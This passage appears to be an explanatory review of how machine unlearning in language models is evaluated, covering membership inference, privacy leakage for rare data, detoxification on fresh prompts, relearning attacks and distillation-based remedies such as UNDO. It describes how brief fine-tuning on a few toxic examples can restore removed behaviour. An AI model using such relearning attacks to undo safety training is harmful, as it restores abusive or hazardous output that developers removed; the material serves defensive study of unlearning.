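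The nearest-class test detects a real failure, but it checks the same pattern that tilted reweighting was designed to reproduce. A method that fails it can still do fairly well on another demanding test. The nearest-class test also needs at least one retrained network for comparison, which is easy to get for CIFAR-10 but rarely possible for a large language model. A linear probe tests the stricter aim that no new classifier should be able to recognise the class, but even retrained networks fail that test.

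### Why membership inference is the wrong test for a behaviour

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that membership inference is the wrong test when the aim is to remove a dangerous behaviour. It checks only whether the examples in the forget set were in the training data, so it can miss a model that is still abusive, such as the model in the invented table that was retrained without the flagged comments. They point out that a successful attack on examples of the same kind outside the forget set would reveal the problem.

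The forget set may not come from the model's training data. In that case, a membership attack can't test whether the removal worked, because it would have nothing to detect even before unlearning.

Running membership inference attacks on the unlisted comments would still measure behaviour only indirectly. A model can retain traces of a particular insult but never write anything like it, or it can learn to write insults from thousands of comments without retaining a detectable trace of any one of them. To measure behaviour directly, the developer has to prompt the model and read what it writes. Membership inference is still the right test for a separate request, where the people who wrote the flagged comments ask for those comments to be deleted.

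Triantafillou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to MUSE, a benchmark whose measures include verbatim recall, retained knowledge and privacy leakage. They see no reason to require every unlearning method to do well on all of these measures.

### Rare data leaks more

Even where membership inference is the right test, an average result can understate the risk to the people most exposed. Researchers usually choose the forget set at random, so it contains few of the unusual examples that models tend to memorise most strongly. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) measured how much difference this makes.

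One of their datasets was the Enron emails, in which the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and the Pennsylvania code 484 appears once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and then removed 1% of them in three different ways:

- In the random case, they removed emails chosen at random.
- In the "canary" case, they changed the area codes in those same emails to the rarest one before training. Any difference from the random case must therefore come from the area code.
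- In the minority case, they removed the emails that really did contain the rarest codes.

They scored privacy leakage as

(AUROC on the unlearned model − AUROC on the retrained model) / AUROC on the retrained model,

where AUROC measures how well an attack separates removed emails from unseen ones. If the attack scores 0.60 on the unlearned model and 0.50 on the retrained one, the leakage is 0.2. Zero is ideal, and a negative score means that the model has forgotten too much. The table gives the results for an attack based on the model's loss. Langevin unlearning adds random noise to every training step, both in the original training and during unlearning.

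| Method | Random emails | Same emails with a rare code | Emails with the rarest codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.183 | 0.271 | 0.327 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |

Leakage was at least 20% higher for rare data in most cases across three kinds of personal detail, two language models and three attacks. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst of the three results instead of the random one.

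Much of the gap existed before any unlearning, so it mainly reflects how strongly the model had memorised rare emails. SCRUB reduced leakage by 12% for random emails but only 6% for the rarest, while gradient ascent reduced it by 53% and 63% respectively. Each method was limited to the computation needed for ten passes over the forget set, so longer runs might have removed more.

The pattern was less consistent with the larger Llama 2 7B. After gradient ascent, the leakage score was −0.562 for random emails and −0.464 for the rarest, so the random ones were further from the target. In these experiments, "minority" means any rare value in the data, such as an area code, an email domain or the year of a court judgment. The experiments did not compare ethnic or religious groups, though people whose names or dialects are rare in a training set could plausibly face the same problem.

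### Fresh prompts

A test of behaviour needs prompts that the unlearning method did not train on. According to work that Triantafillou and colleagues discuss, gradient ascent can stop a model from writing a particular sentence but make paraphrases of it more likely. Repeating the training prompts and checking for the old answers would not reveal this.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of test prompts can change which method appears to work better. It compares DPO with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the internal features behind harmful output. On prompts like those used in training, circuit breakers reduced GPT-2 Medium's average toxicity score more, from 0.281 to 0.120, compared with 0.144 for DPO. On RealToxicityPrompts, which neither method had trained on,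 DPO reduced the score more, from 0.513 to 0.224, compared with 0.332 for circuit breakers.

For social bias, fresh prompts should include questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Dianqing Liu and colleagues found that BiasUnlearn reduced a chatbot's bias in answering questions, but that its bias scores were still much higher on questions of this kind.

### Bringing the behaviour back

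A model can avoid its old behaviour on new prompts and still return to it after a few more training steps. Researchers check for this with a relearning test, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and measure the behaviour again. They may fine-tune on a few examples from the forget set, to simulate someone deliberately undoing the removal, or on harmless data, to simulate a customer adapting the model for an ordinary purpose.

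Most relearning tests concern hazardous knowledge or private facts. Few researchers seem to have tried them on toxic language, and tests on social bias appear to be even rarer. The 2026 paper by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues is one exception. Its method, REPO, trains a small network to distinguish toxic from harmless text using the language model's features for each token. It also trains the language model to make the features of toxic and harmless text indistinguishable, while a KL term keeps its predictions on harmless text close to the original model's.

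The table gives toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts. Without any unlearning, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma 2B scored 0.486.

| Model and method | After unlearning | After training on 10 toxic examples | After training on 1,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
| GPT-2, DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 |
| GPT-2, RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.362 |
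| GPT-2, circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.314 |
| Gemma, REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |
| Gemma, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.453 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.344 |
| Gemma, circuit breakers | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.421 |

Training GPT-2 on ten toxic examples undid nearly half of DPO's reduction in toxicity and less than a third of REPO's. REPO was the most resistant of the methods that had substantially reduced toxicity, although the paper's abstract overstates this by describing it as stopping relearning attacks. Training on harmless data had almost no effect, except on Gemma after DPO.

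Some of the increase may be new learning rather than recovery. GPT-2 with circuit breakers reached 0.678 after ten examples, well above the original model, and a model that had never seen an insult would presumably also learn something from ten of them. The main results do not include a model trained without toxic text and then given the same ten examples. That comparison would show how much of the old behaviour was still in the weights.

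### Why matching the answers is not enough

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did make such a comparison, though not for toxic language. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. After that, any test of the bilingual model's answers would have indicated that it had forgotten Korean.

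Next they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, trying several step sizes and taking the worst case. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. But a new network with random weights, first trained to copy the same answers, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A similar experiment, where models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result. A model can therefore match a retrained model's answers almost exactly and still hold the removed ability in its weights.

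This led to a two-step remedy. The developer applies an existing unlearning method to the model, then trains a new network with random weights to copy the model's answers on the original training text, a process called distillation. The new network learns the behavior the unlearned model shows, but not the abilities it suppresses. In some tests, the new network resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. But the first step has to work well. Distillation helped less after RMU, which had suppressed multiplication and division less cleanly than another method.

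Training a new network takes about as much computation as retraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. Their method, UNDO, changes every weight θ to

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, and then distils the unlearned model's answers into the damaged copy. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and noise of 0.3, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.4 · 0.50 + 0.6 · 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.218. A larger α destroys more of the hidden ability but makes the repair take longer.

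At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. About 30% of the computation gave roughly half the benefit. On Gemma 2 2B, UNDO also made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled on too little text, equal to 0.015% of the original training corpus.

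One objection is that this is a more complicated form of data filtering. Roughly, a model unlearned with RMU produces noise when a text looks harmful and answers normally otherwise. A developer could instead train a classifier on the same few labels, use it to skip the harmful text, and distil the original model on the rest.

The researchers reply that the original model's predictions can leak what the filter was meant to remove, even on harmless text. For example, after the words "You are such a", a model trained on many toxic comments gives some probability to insults, even if the sentence in the training data ends with "good friend". A new network that copies those probabilities learns the insults too. The researchers also point out that unlearning lets them observe and adjust the model's behaviour before distillation, whereas the effects of filtering appear only after training.

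The classifier in the objection would need equally few labels, so the saving in labels is not a strong reply. The leak is a better one, but the evidence for it is thin. In a preliminary experiment with simple stories, filtering followed by distillation failed to prevent relearning, but it worked better in the English and Korean setting. Unlearned models can also leak. In another experiment with simple stories, the researchers made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into a new model, which was still vulnerable to relearning. They say training from scratch on filtered text would have prevented this. Toxic language could be a hard case for both approaches because insults, unlike Korean, share most of their words with ordinary English.
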